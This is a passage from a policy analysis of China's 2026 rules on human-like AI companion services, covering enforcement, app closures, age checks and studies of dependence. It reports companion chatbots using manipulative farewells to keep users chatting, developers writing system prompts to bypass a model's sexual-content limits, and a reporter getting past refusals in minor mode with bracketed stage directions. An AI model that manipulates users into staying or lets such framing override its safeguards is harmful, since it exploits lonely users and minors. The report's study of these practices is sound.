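Article 25 requires app stores to help enforce the rules. A store that finds a violation must reject, attach a warning to, suspend or remove the app. This lets regulators reach many small developers through a few large companies.

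Under Article 30, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and require the company to suspend new registrations. If the company refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may also fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered people's lives or health and caused harm.

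Thirty users with one claim each under California's SB 243 could together recover about as much as the largest of these fines. The fines are low partly because of the Measures' legal rank. A 2021 State Council notice limits the fines a ministry can set on its own to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan in some cases, including violations that harm people's lives or health. Fines for breaking data law can be far higher, up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover under the Personal Information Protection Law.

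Closing the service would usually cost a company more than the fine. An app with 10 million monthly users, 5 percent of whom pay 30 yuan a month, would lose 15 million yuan in subscriptions if it closed for a month. That is 75 times the largest fine in the Measures, 200,000 yuan. An app with 100,000 monthly users and the same share of subscribers would lose 150,000 yuan, less than that fine.

But a shutdown is too harsh a penalty for a missing break reminder, and regulators may hesitate to impose it on a popular app. It would also punish users, who would lose their companions as Replika's users in Italy did. The power to stop new registrations is more useful for ordinary violations because it puts pressure on the company without separating existing users from their chatbots.

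### From the draft to the final text

The table compares the main provisions of the draft, in Geopolitechs' translation, with those of the final version.

| Subject | 2025 draft | 2026 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| User explicitly raises suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over; provider tells guardian or emergency contact | Provider helps and tells guardian or emergency contact; no human takeover required |
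| Companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's explicit consent | No virtual intimate relationships; parental consent for other services under 14 |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
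| AI reminder | Also at first use and each new login | No special rule for logins |
| Excessive catering to users | Not mentioned | Banned if it leads to dependence and damages relationships |
| Parents' requests to delete a child's chats | Included | Not included |
| Fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The CAC doesn't appear to have explained these changes individually, but critics had objected to several provisions it dropped. Singer and Sheehan called the human takeover "a striking and logistically complicated requirement". If one in a thousand of an app's million daily users talked about suicide, and each conversation took half an hour, the company would need more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts every day. They also cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly entering a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

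Dropping the takeover solves both problems, but it also means that no human has to read the conversation before the provider contacts someone close to the user, which it must still do. A company could let software decide when to call a user's mother. A person who checked the conversation without joining it could catch some mistakes without startling the user, but the Measures don't require this.

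Geopolitechs explains that nearly all consumer AI products in China trained on users' conversations by default and let users opt out, as national standards allowed. It says the draft training rule would have made such data "almost impossible to obtain". Singer and Sheehan predicted in February 2026 that the CAC would soften or remove the rule because it would damage China's competitiveness in AI. The final version narrowed the rule to sensitive information.

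The draft gave parents the right to have their child's chat history deleted. To illustrate the difficulty, Geopolitechs gave the hypothetical example of a 16-year-old who had confided in a virtual companion for years, until a parent emailed the company and had the whole history deleted. The Measures omit this right, though China's 2024 regulations on minors still provide for such requests.

The final text is harsher on this teenager in another respect, because she loses her companion altogether if it is a virtual partner, whatever she or her parents want. Companies had three months between the rules' publication and their start date to prepare users, but the Measures contain no special arrangements for minors already attached to a virtual partner.

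The CAC's reason for removing the ban on imitating older people's relatives is less clear. The ban could have made it harder for fraudsters to use a virtual son to deceive an older person, but it would also have prevented a widow from talking to an imitation of her late husband. It fitted poorly with the government's aim of promoting AI companionship for older people, which China Daily lists among the uses the final rules support.

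Another draft regulation, which the CAC published in April 2026, deals with part of the same problem. It applies to digital humans, meaning virtual figures with a face, voice or other recognisable identity. Duan and colleagues report that companies would need separate consent to build such a figure from a person's sensitive information, and that the draft covers imitations of the dead. An 80-year-old woman could have a virtual son if her real son agreed to the use of his face. The consent requirement would protect the son's rights but wouldn't reduce his mother's dependence on the chatbot.

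### Defining "emotional interaction"

Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese regulators increasingly write general duties into a regulation and leave the definitions and tests to technical standards. The regulation on labelling AI-generated content and its standard took effect on the same day in September 2025, but companion services have had to comply with the Measures before the accompanying standard is ready.

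The rules had to define which services they covered because most chatbots can sound sympathetic when a user is upset. Geopolitechs doubted whether the draft covered general-purpose chatbots and language tutors. Singer and Sheehan thought its wording could cover nearly all public chatbots, but expected the CAC to avoid imposing such a heavy burden on the industry. They suggested that regulators might apply the rules to a type of conversation, whichever product it occurred in.

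Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of the standards committee TC260, proposed a test for identifying such conversations in the draft. He set three criteria:

- the system has an emotion-recognition function that is switched on
- the results of that recognition affect its replies
- it uses a "structured empathetic style".

A conversation counts as emotional interaction if the system meets at least two of the criteria. A homework assistant that detects a student's frustration and gives gentler explanations meets the first two, so the conversation counts. A greeting-card app that always writes warmly but never assesses the user's mood meets only the third, so its conversations don't.

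A system can't use emotion recognition in its replies unless recognition is switched on, so any system that meets the second criterion also meets the first and passes the test. The empathetic style affects the outcome only when a system recognises emotions but doesn't use the results in its replies. In effect, Hong's test mainly measures whether the chatbot adapts to the user's mood.

Even that is hard to check in modern language models, because they can respond to sadness in a message without a separate emotion detector that an inspector could find and switch off. A standard would have to specify whether this ability counts as recognition. If it does, most general assistants will pass the test, but if it doesn't, a company could leave out a labelled emotion module and still build an affectionate companion.

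The final text solves part of the problem by requiring *ongoing* emotional interaction, which Hong's test doesn't measure. The homework assistant can detect frustration in one lesson without becoming a companion. The standard still has to specify how many conversations over what period count as ongoing. A work assistant that usually helps with spreadsheets but spends three nights discussing the user's divorce would be a difficult case.

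Dong and Wang propose judging the relationship by four factors: whether the interaction continues over time, whether the system adapts to a particular person, whether its emotional replies go beyond a task, and whether its main purpose is something other than completing a task. A service needn't meet all four. Their test distinguishes the homework assistant from a virtual girlfriend better than Hong's does, but it leaves more to officials' judgment, and a company can't easily predict how many factors will be enough.

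They would also list covered services, including AI pets, virtual idols that form lasting bonds with users, non-medical emotional support, and simulated relatives, teachers, students or colleagues. Game characters would be exempt if they discussed only the game and avoided subjects such as self-harm. The list would settle many ordinary cases, but a general assistant that people use for company would still have to be assessed using the factors.

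The standard was still under revision in April 2026. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives its title as "Basic Security Requirements for Anthropomorphic Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence". The standard will be mandatory and have a basic and an enhanced level. Experts were still debating how finely to classify services, how to deal with over-reliance, how users could delete a chatbot's memories, and how to protect children.

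A new AI security group within TC260 is responsible for the standard. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group, and its 89 member organisations include the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The group's leaders expected approval for publication in April 2027. If they meet that date, companies will have operated under the Measures for about nine months without the standard.

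TC260 is also preparing guidelines on AI that involves minors, and USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026) lists 16 August 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft. Until the standards are final, a company that is unsure whether the rules cover its service can reduce its risk by assuming they do, but it would then have to assess features that the CAC may never have intended to regulate.

### Emotional monitoring and privacy

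A company can't respond to dependence or suicidal intentions without examining what users write. The draft explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final text instead calls for providers to identify safety risks, but it still requires extra reminders for dependent users and a response to extreme moods, so providers still have to monitor emotions to some extent.

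This monitoring produces highly private records. In Legal Affairs Reference, Xin warns that users confide in the chatbot while the platform can profit from what they disclose. Model developers, platform operators and character creators may all handle the data. Xin supports the Measures but considers it an open question how far a platform should intervene, since it has to respect users' autonomy as well as protect them.

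The American states also require companies to look for suicidal messages, but the Chinese rules go further by requiring them to respond to signs of dependence and to inform a third person about an adult user. Even with a good detector, companies would make many unnecessary calls. Suppose 100 of an app's million daily users are in real danger, and the software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,090 people, roughly 11 out of 12 of them wrongly.

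A high error rate doesn't by itself make the duty wrong, because a false alarm may embarrass a user but a missed case may result in a death. However, users may stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they learn that it may contact their families. A company could reduce this risk by having trained staff review flagged messages, but the staff would need access to private conversations. The Measures let companies decide whether to do this.

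### Political content

Article 8 contains political censorship as well as the rules that protect users. Its first item bans content that incites subversion of state power, violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of history that undermine the Communist Party's version. The draft called for training data to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture", but that phrase is not in the final text.

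Political limits can interfere with emotional support. A chatbot may change the subject when a user is grieving for a relative killed in the 1989 crackdown, as Xiaoice did when people asked about Tiananmen. This is more troubling because the company that monitors the user's mood must also control political content and keep network logs. The ban on sharing conversations with third parties does not apply where other laws provide otherwise.

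One defence of the Measures is that the 2023 generative AI measures already imposed the political rules, so removing them from Article 8 would change little about what a Chinese chatbot may discuss. The provisions on dependence and goodbyes would also be just as useful in a country without censorship. But combining these provisions with political rules makes enforcement harder to judge from outside. An app may be suspended for manipulating lonely users or for saying something forbidden about the Party, and the number of suspensions alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

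### Model makers and vulnerable adults

Dong and Wang raise two further objections. The first concerns companies that build a companion app on someone else's language model. The draft defined a provider as anyone offering a human-like service, but the final text does not define the term. Article 11 nonetheless gives providers duties over training data, which a small app developer may never have seen.

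They would divide the duties between the app company and the model maker. The app company would bear most of the responsibility for users' dependence, because it controls the persona, the interface and the contact with users, and earns money from their attachment. The model maker would be responsible for its training data and basic safety. It would be liable for harm in the app only if it knew, or should have known, about a dangerous use and did nothing reasonable to limit it. This is sensible as long as the "should have known" standard is enforced, because a model maker can often see from the instructions it receives that an app is running virtual partners.

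Their second objection is that the Measures identify vulnerable people by age. Minors and older people get special rules, while an adult with a serious mental illness gets only the protections that apply to everyone. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, also recognises vulnerability due to disability or a person's social or economic situation.

Dong and Wang propose that companies test users before giving them access to high-risk features such as a customised virtual partner. Companies would set the level of protection based on a questionnaire, age verification and the user's behaviour, much as banks assess whether an investment suits a customer. They would repeat the test when the user's behaviour changed noticeably, and users could challenge the result and ask for a human review.

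The proposal would direct help to the adults most likely to need it, but it would greatly expand monitoring. People who want a virtual partner would have to reveal their mental state to a company before the first conversation, and those who feared being refused would have a reason to lie. Dong and Wang try to limit these problems by barring companies from using the results for marketing or pricing, and generally from excluding people because of them. Giving every adult stronger default protections, such as a break reminder that comes from the company rather than from the character, would be less intrusive.

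## How Chinese companion apps changed under the rules

By July 2026, when the Measures took effect, Xiaoice had lost its lead, and people in China who wanted an AI companion could choose between two newer kinds of product. One kind is apps that specialise in companionship, the most prominent of which are Xingye, from the Shanghai company MiniMax; Maoxiang, from TikTok's owner ByteDance; and Zhumengdao, which has ties to Tencent. Users choose or invent a character with a look, a personality and a history, then role-play a story with it, often a romance.

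Other people built companions inside general assistants. ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao all let users create "agents". The word usually means an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, but in these apps it also covered any character with a fixed persona and its own chat history. Doubao had more than 8 million agents and 26 million monthly users in May 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users.

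### Enforcement before the Measures

The authorities were already acting against companion apps, mainly over sexual content. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that MiniMax withdrew Glow, an earlier companion app, from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content. Its product manager said 80 percent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they created.

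In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned Zhumengdao over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. In a summons, officials formally warn a company and tell it what to correct. In spring 2026 reporters for Southern Metropolis Daily tested Zhumengdao and several smaller apps. The newspaper recalls in *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that they found minor modes a child could skip with one tap, unclear AI labels and sexualised characters. One chatbot told a supposed middle-school pupil that it was never too early for love.

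The makers of another companion app, Alien Chat, went to prison. The Yangtze Evening Post summarises the trial judgment in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). The defendants began developing the app in May 2023 and connected it to an overseas language model. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to bypass its limits on sexual content. They also promoted popular characters with a ranking and rewarded their creators. About 116,000 people registered, and 24,000 of them paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $535,000).

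Police arrested the app's two main developers in April 2024 after complaints from users. Examiners then looked at 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29 percent, as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users. Paying users may have been more interested in sex than those who didn't pay, but sexual chat was clearly a normal use of the app among them.

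In September 2025 a Shanghai district court sentenced one developer to four years and the other to one and a half years for making obscene material for profit. Both appealed. On 3 December 2026 a higher court left the sentences unchanged but convicted the developers of both making and disseminating such material, according to Beijing News's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026).

Police detained one of the men for making obscene material, but prosecutors prosecuted him for disseminating it. It is hard to decide who makes a sexual chat when a user types a request and a model writes the reply. The trial court held the developers responsible mainly because their prompts had enabled the model to keep producing such replies. In January 2026, the judges adjourned the first appeal hearing to consider whether experts should explain the technology.

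A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, dealt with the same question in a case against six people who ran a sex chatbot. The service sold pornographic pictures as well as chats, so it was less like an ordinary companion app than Alien Chat was. The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. All six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, as Legal Daily reports in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

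### What criminal liability adds

Alien Chat's income was 18 times the largest fine in the 2026 Measures. A company with that income could pay the fine and keep most of the money, though regulators could also close the service. Prison sentences apply to the developers personally, even if they earned little. The Yuyao group collected only about 170,000 yuan, less than the largest fine.

Chinese criminal law also applies when the users are adults. A Chinese developer could go to prison for restoring erotic role-play, as Luka legally did for Replika's existing users in 2023.

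Neither case was about attachment, and prosecutors couldn't use these laws against a chatbot that only pleads with users not to leave. Both groups had also deliberately broken a model's safeguards, so the judgments are a poor guide to how courts would treat a model that occasionally produces explicit text despite a company's filters. The Yuyao judge told Legal Daily that courts should distinguish private, on-demand output from mass distribution, and take into account how easily AI produces huge numbers of files. Developers still can't be sure what the law prohibits, so they have a strong reason to filter more than it requires.

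### The July closures

The largest platforms responded to the Measures by closing their custom agents. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. On 3 July ByteDance announced that it would close Doubao's custom agents on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect, citing only "product function adjustments". The next day Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

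The closures ran slightly behind this timetable. A Beijing News reporter could still open recommended agents in both apps on the afternoon of 15 July, according to the newspaper's article *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026). Doubao's agents disappeared that evening and Qwen's late that night. ByteDance let users view and save their old chats until 15 October and directed them to Maoxiang, where they could create new characters. Alibaba told Qwen users that they would lose access to their chats and settings once the service closed.

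The Measures didn't require any of this, because they still allow adults to have AI companions. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that a task agent that remembers a user's feelings can gradually turn into a companion and come under the rules. She said the platforms had too many agents to check individually, so they shut them all down. She added that nobody has set a numerical threshold for when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's distress calls for intervention.

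Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) that long-term memory and persona settings were closely connected to the closures, because together they can create a continuing emotional bond. Tian Feng, an AI commentator, emphasised the workload. Doubao and Qwen have far more users than the threshold for a safety assessment, and they would have been responsible for every character those users made. By his count, regulators in Shanghai had already removed 14,000 agents for violations.

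Keeping companions in a separate app, Maoxiang, also protects ByteDance's main product, Doubao. If regulators suspended Maoxiang over its virtual companions, hundreds of millions of people could still use Doubao for homework and spreadsheets. A company with only one app has a harder choice between building a full system of checks and no longer offering companionship.

Adults could still find virtual partners in the specialised apps. One app, EVE, stopped serving minors and required all users to verify their identity. MoMood, which had suspended its service on 21 May to make changes, was running again by 14 July. Its adult users had to enter a name, an identity number and an emergency contact, while minors could use only characters for English practice or emotional support.

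The robot maker UBTech was more cautious than the law required. On 30 June it launched lifelike companion robots for adults, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (about $17,700 to $146,000). It told Southern Metropolis Daily that the robots offered companionship but were "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner", although the Measures' ban on virtual partners wouldn't have applied to these customers.

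### How the apps identify minors

On 14 July, the day before the rules took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily published a test of ten companion apps, *AI拟人化新规前夜* (2026). All ten had a minor mode, but only two verified ages. Talkmaker asked new users whether they were 18 and made those who said yes enter a name and identity number. Zhumengdao checked the conversation for clues and demanded identification as soon as a reporter wrote "I'm a 12-year-old student". Most of the others only suggested minor mode in a pop-up, and one let people start a romance without an account.

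Minor mode didn't reliably prevent intimate relationships. When a reporter posing as a child tested it, a Maoxiang character agreed to be the reporter's father and asked to be the only one to hear the child's private thoughts. On Zhumengdao, a character called the Praise Simulator hesitated, then agreed to become the reporter's partner and asked the reporter to swear never to like anyone else.

Some apps refused such requests at first, but the reporter got around this by adding a stage direction in brackets, which said that time had passed and that the user and the character had developed feelings for each other. Several characters then treated the romance as established. The filters evidently checked each message separately, without keeping track of the relationship or the user's age.

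Beijing Daily tested the main apps again as the rules took effect. Its report, *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026), found that new users of Xingye, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao could still start without identifying themselves. Maoxiang showed a warning when someone claimed to be 13, and also when one user mentioned growing taller. Users could close the warning and continue.

The apps became much more limited for users they did identify as minors. One such user said that characters they had talked to for a long time had vanished, and that they couldn't change the age setting back. Maoxiang still displayed an English teacher and a physics teacher in minor mode, but neither would open. Zhumengdao limited minors to 40 minutes of use a day and 200 yuan of spending a month, and reminded them to take a break every 15 minutes. The Measures set none of these figures. The Praise Simulator was one of the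 few characters Zhumengdao still offered to children aged 9 to 15, though the company may have changed the character's replies by then.

Children were already discussing using a parent's identity card to get around the checks, as some had done with online games. One wrote that it would be best if the apps didn't scan faces.

### Losing a character

Many adults lost their companions too, because the closures at Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao applied to everyone. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, had spent about two years talking to a Doubao agent based on a video-game character, at times for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that the agent had pulled her out of self-doubt. She understood the business and legal reasons for the closure but thought ByteDance had disregarded what users had invested in these relationships.

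After her boyfriend died in a road accident in June, one woman used Doubao to create an agent with a clone of his voice. She received the closure notice four days after she finished it, and told China Newsweek in *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) that she felt she had lost him again. Another user noticed a change well before July. In April, an agent playing a gentle older sister became colder and refused a hug because the user was too young. The user suspected that the company had already begun adjusting its characters.

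Replika's users had mourned in much the same way in 2023. This time, people had at least some notice, and Doubao's users had three months to save their chats. But Doubao and Maoxiang don't share servers, so users doubted that a character rebuilt in Maoxiang would be the one they knew.

For some people, grief and dependence were hard to separate. A user surnamed Chen modelled an agent on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She described the chats as an addiction that made her cling to the past. After the closure she paid for a copy on another platform, but it never felt the same. Her case supports the regulators' concern about dependence, but it also suggests that removing the chatbot doesn't end the dependence.

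Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that society doesn't recognise this kind of grief. She would prefer better platform rules over bans, and wants users to have ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. The Measures let users copy their chat histories, but don't require platforms to help them mourn or move a character elsewhere.

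### From July to December

Users of the closed agents moved to Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao and smaller apps, some of which bought ads to attract them. Beijing Daily reports in *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) that users swapped advice on transferring a character's personality and evading the new platform's restrictions. The closures therefore moved some demand from general assistants to apps that rely much more on emotional attachment.

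Regulators followed with short campaigns on selected problems. In July the CAC began a four-month campaign on protecting minors online. Its targets included AI characters that produce suggestive content and modes for minors that children can easily leave, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026). On 15 July the newspaper found sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl, on the app Miaowu Xiaoshouji, even though the app had just added identity checks. By early September the CAC was also running the second phase of a wider campaign against the misuse of AI, People's Daily Online (2026) reported.

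Local officials could also have an app removed from stores. EchoMe was removed after the spring investigation, when the internet regulator in its Hangzhou district told the company to fix its problems, and it was still unavailable on 21 July. The heaviest penalties were the prison sentences in the Alien Chat and Yuyao cases, which were imposed under criminal law for conduct before the Measures took effect. Xingye remained on the market, and the download site 3DM listed a version updated on 8 October.

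### Xingye at home, Talkie abroad

MiniMax offers Xingye in China and Talkie in other countries. Because one company runs both apps, comparing them can help separate the effects of law from those of business. Beijing Daily tested only Xingye, so the table compares Xingye's features with the duties American law places on a companion app such as Talkie.

| Subject | Xingye in July 2026 | Chinese law | California and New York |
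|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | Many romantic characters; a small selection in minor mode | Virtual partners banned for minors, allowed for adults | Allowed for adults; new limits for minors from 2027 |
| Age checks | No compulsory identity check for new users; minor mode asks for a guardian's identity number | "Effective measures" to identify minors | No general check under the 2025 laws; stricter duties from 2027 |
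| Time | No logins from 10 pm to 6 am in minor mode | Reminder every two hours for all users; time settings for minors | California: break reminder every three hours for known minors; one-hour sessions by default from July 2027 |
| AI notice | Small grey text, often hard to see | Must tell all users | New York: at the start and every three hours; California: if users might be misled |
| Sexual content | Suggestive characters and relationships | Obscene material is a crime, even for adults | No general ban for adults; some limits for minors |

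The night-time lock most plausibly comes from Chinese regulation, though not directly from the Measures. The CAC's 2023 draft on minor mode proposed the same hours for phones. A company would have little commercial reason to lock out paying users every night, and neither American state requires such a lock. The request for a guardian's details is consistent with the Measures.

The filtering of sexual content is harder to attribute to one cause. Chinese developers could face criminal charges for sexual content, but Apple and Google also restrict pornography in their stores, so Talkie would need filters even where erotic chat between an adult and a chatbot is legal. Glow was removed from Chinese app stores more than three years before the Measures. Political filtering is easier to attribute, since Chinese law requires it and American law doesn't.

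Romance for adults is legal in both countries, so the market explains it better than the law does. The market also better explains Xingye's in-app payments. After about ten exchanges, the app notified a Beijing Daily reporter that a character had recorded some new secrets, which might be about the user. Reading them cost 400 "diamonds", or 4 yuan. A record of a declaration of love cost 200 diamonds, and viewing the character's private notes or current status cost 250 to 400.

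Xingye and Talkie together had 1.39 million paying users in the first nine months of 2025, according to MiniMax prospectus figures in the same report. These users spent $7.56 million on purchases and subscriptions, or about $5.40 each. The two apps brought in $18.75 million in total, 35 percent of the company's revenue. The remaining $11 million or so presumably came mostly from advertising, which brings in more when people stay longer. MiniMax therefore has a similar reason to encourage users to become attached in both markets, whatever the local law requires.

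Zhang Shule, an entertainment industry analyst, told Beijing Daily that companion apps had come to resemble games as they were before regulators imposed licensing and anti-addiction rules on them. He suggested clearly priced subscriptions and a temporary ban on the most manipulative of the apps that start free and then charge users to unlock the story. A spending cap for minors doesn't limit spending by adults, including those who pay every evening to read what a virtual boyfriend has written about them.

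### The loneliness that remains

Some Chinese critics argue that the restrictions don't address why people wanted these companions. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, a column in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Phoebe Zhang (2026) calls on policymakers to support people who seek social comfort. She mentions a woman who said that others called her melodramatic when she talked about her misfortunes, and that only AI listened. Zhang has tried AI relationships and understands the appeal of a lover who remembers details and almost always agrees.

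Officials and experts at state institutions reply that the rules don't oppose companionship. Huang Wenhong, of a state research institute for the electronics and information industry, told 科技日报 that the Measures add safeguards to these services without holding back custom agents. The Measures also encourage some uses, such as support for people with special needs (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Xinhua that users who confuse a chatbot with a real relationship should be encouraged to talk to friends and family.

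This reply is convincing as a defence of the rules' intentions, since the platforms decided to close every agent, but it is less convincing on loneliness. Advice to talk to friends and family doesn't help someone whose friends and family have stopped listening, and the Measures can't create the missing relationships. A chatbot may not cure loneliness either. Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) cites a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions could ease loneliness but linked long-term use to more anxiety and depression. That link alone doesn't show that the chatbots were the cause.

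The same article describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, who talks to a smart speaker every day. She likes that it never loses patience when she repeats a question. The government wants more such companionship for older people, but the Fudan psychologist Wang Zhechen says they tend to become attached to AI because it is patient and always available.

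## Whether reminders, time limits and age checks work

Between them, the laws of China, California and New York rely on notices, time rules, age checks, duties to respond to suicidal users and limits on emotional pressure. Researchers have tested emotional pressure directly, but there is much less evidence on notices and time rules. The best early evidence on how age checks for companion chatbots work in practice comes from Australia.

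### Farewells that keep people talking

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times in each of six popular apps and classified the replies.

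Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie (the app MiniMax offers outside China), 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so a companion can evidently let users leave without manipulating them. The audit can't establish whether the other companies intended the behaviour, because a model trained on romantic fiction may produce clingy replies even if nobody intended it to.

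The team then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | What the chatbot wrote | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time before leaving |
|---|---|---:|---:|
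| Polite goodbye (for comparison) | Wished the user a calm day | – | 16 seconds |
| Hint at something withheld | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Grabbed the user's arm and refused to let go | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to answer | Complained that it hadn't had an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
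| Neediness | Said it existed only for the user and begged | 21% | 42 seconds |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint worked mainly by making them curious. With every tactic, anger also led people to write more, although polite replies were more common than hostile ones. In about three quarters of a sample of 250 conversations that continued, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

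These experiments have limits. The researchers decided when participants said goodbye, so participants had no reason of their own to leave. The polite reply also closed the conversation, while most of the other replies invited an answer. A friendly question such as "What are you doing tonight?" might also have kept people talking, but the team didn't test one. Staying an extra 82 seconds on one occasion isn't emotional dependence, and the researchers didn't check whether participants would have come back more often.

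In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated the company behind it. Neediness and restraint made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the hint made no difference. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid those two tactics, the crudest ones, but little reason to give up the hint, which is the most effective. A regulator that waits for complaints will probably miss the hint.

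China's Measures come closest to covering all of these replies, because they bar providers from prolonging a conversation to stop a user of any age from leaving. New York's ban on emotional appeals to minors, which starts in January 2027, would cover "I need you" but perhaps not "one more thing", which contains no obvious emotion. From July 2027, California's law forbids chatbots to discourage minors from taking breaks, which plausibly covers "one more thing". Neither state gives adults comparable protection. The EU's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and a delay of 82 seconds falls far short of that.

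A rule on farewells would affect a minority of conversations. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in about 12 percent of chats on Flourish and in an earlier laboratory study, and in 23 percent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose with chat length and passed half in the longest chats, so the rule would matter most in the long conversations that worry regulators.

### Heavy use and dependence

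Time rules assume that long use harms people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice).

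Participants used the text version for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and the expressive voice for 6.2. Participants were assigned to versions at random, so this is good evidence that a warmer design increases use.

The results on dependence are harder to interpret. The questionnaire measured how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. Among people who spent the same amount of time, users of the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a scale from 1 to 5 and were slightly less lonely. But the voice affected how long people talked. Someone who chose to type for six minutes a day may have differed from someone who talked for six minutes, so comparing them loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

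With usage held equal, people assigned to discuss personal topics with a chatbot ended slightly lonelier, but slightly less dependent on it, than people who chose their own topics.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. This finding is the most relevant to time limits, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Someone whose best friend moved away during the trial, for example, might have felt lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the fall.

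The participants also differed from the people regulators worry about. Almost three quarters had never used a companion chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer, longer study, which followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. It found that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, and that this may in turn make them lonelier. Repeated surveys help establish which came first, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else, such as losing a job, could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

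Neither study can show what would happen if heavy users had to stop after an hour. To find out, researchers would need to impose that limit on a randomly chosen group of heavy users and compare them with the rest. The effect might differ from person to person, since earlier experiments that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that companions can relieve loneliness by making people feel heard.

### AI reminders

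A reminder that a chatbot is an AI can correct a false belief, which matters for a child whose chatbot claims to be a human therapist. Legislators may also hope that reminders will keep people from becoming attached, but many attached users already know that they are talking to software.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, challenged that hope in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Laestadius says in The Independent that "the evidence does not currently support this idea". The researchers argue that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them, and that confiding then builds attachment. Reminding such users that the chatbot isn't human repeats one of the reasons they like it.

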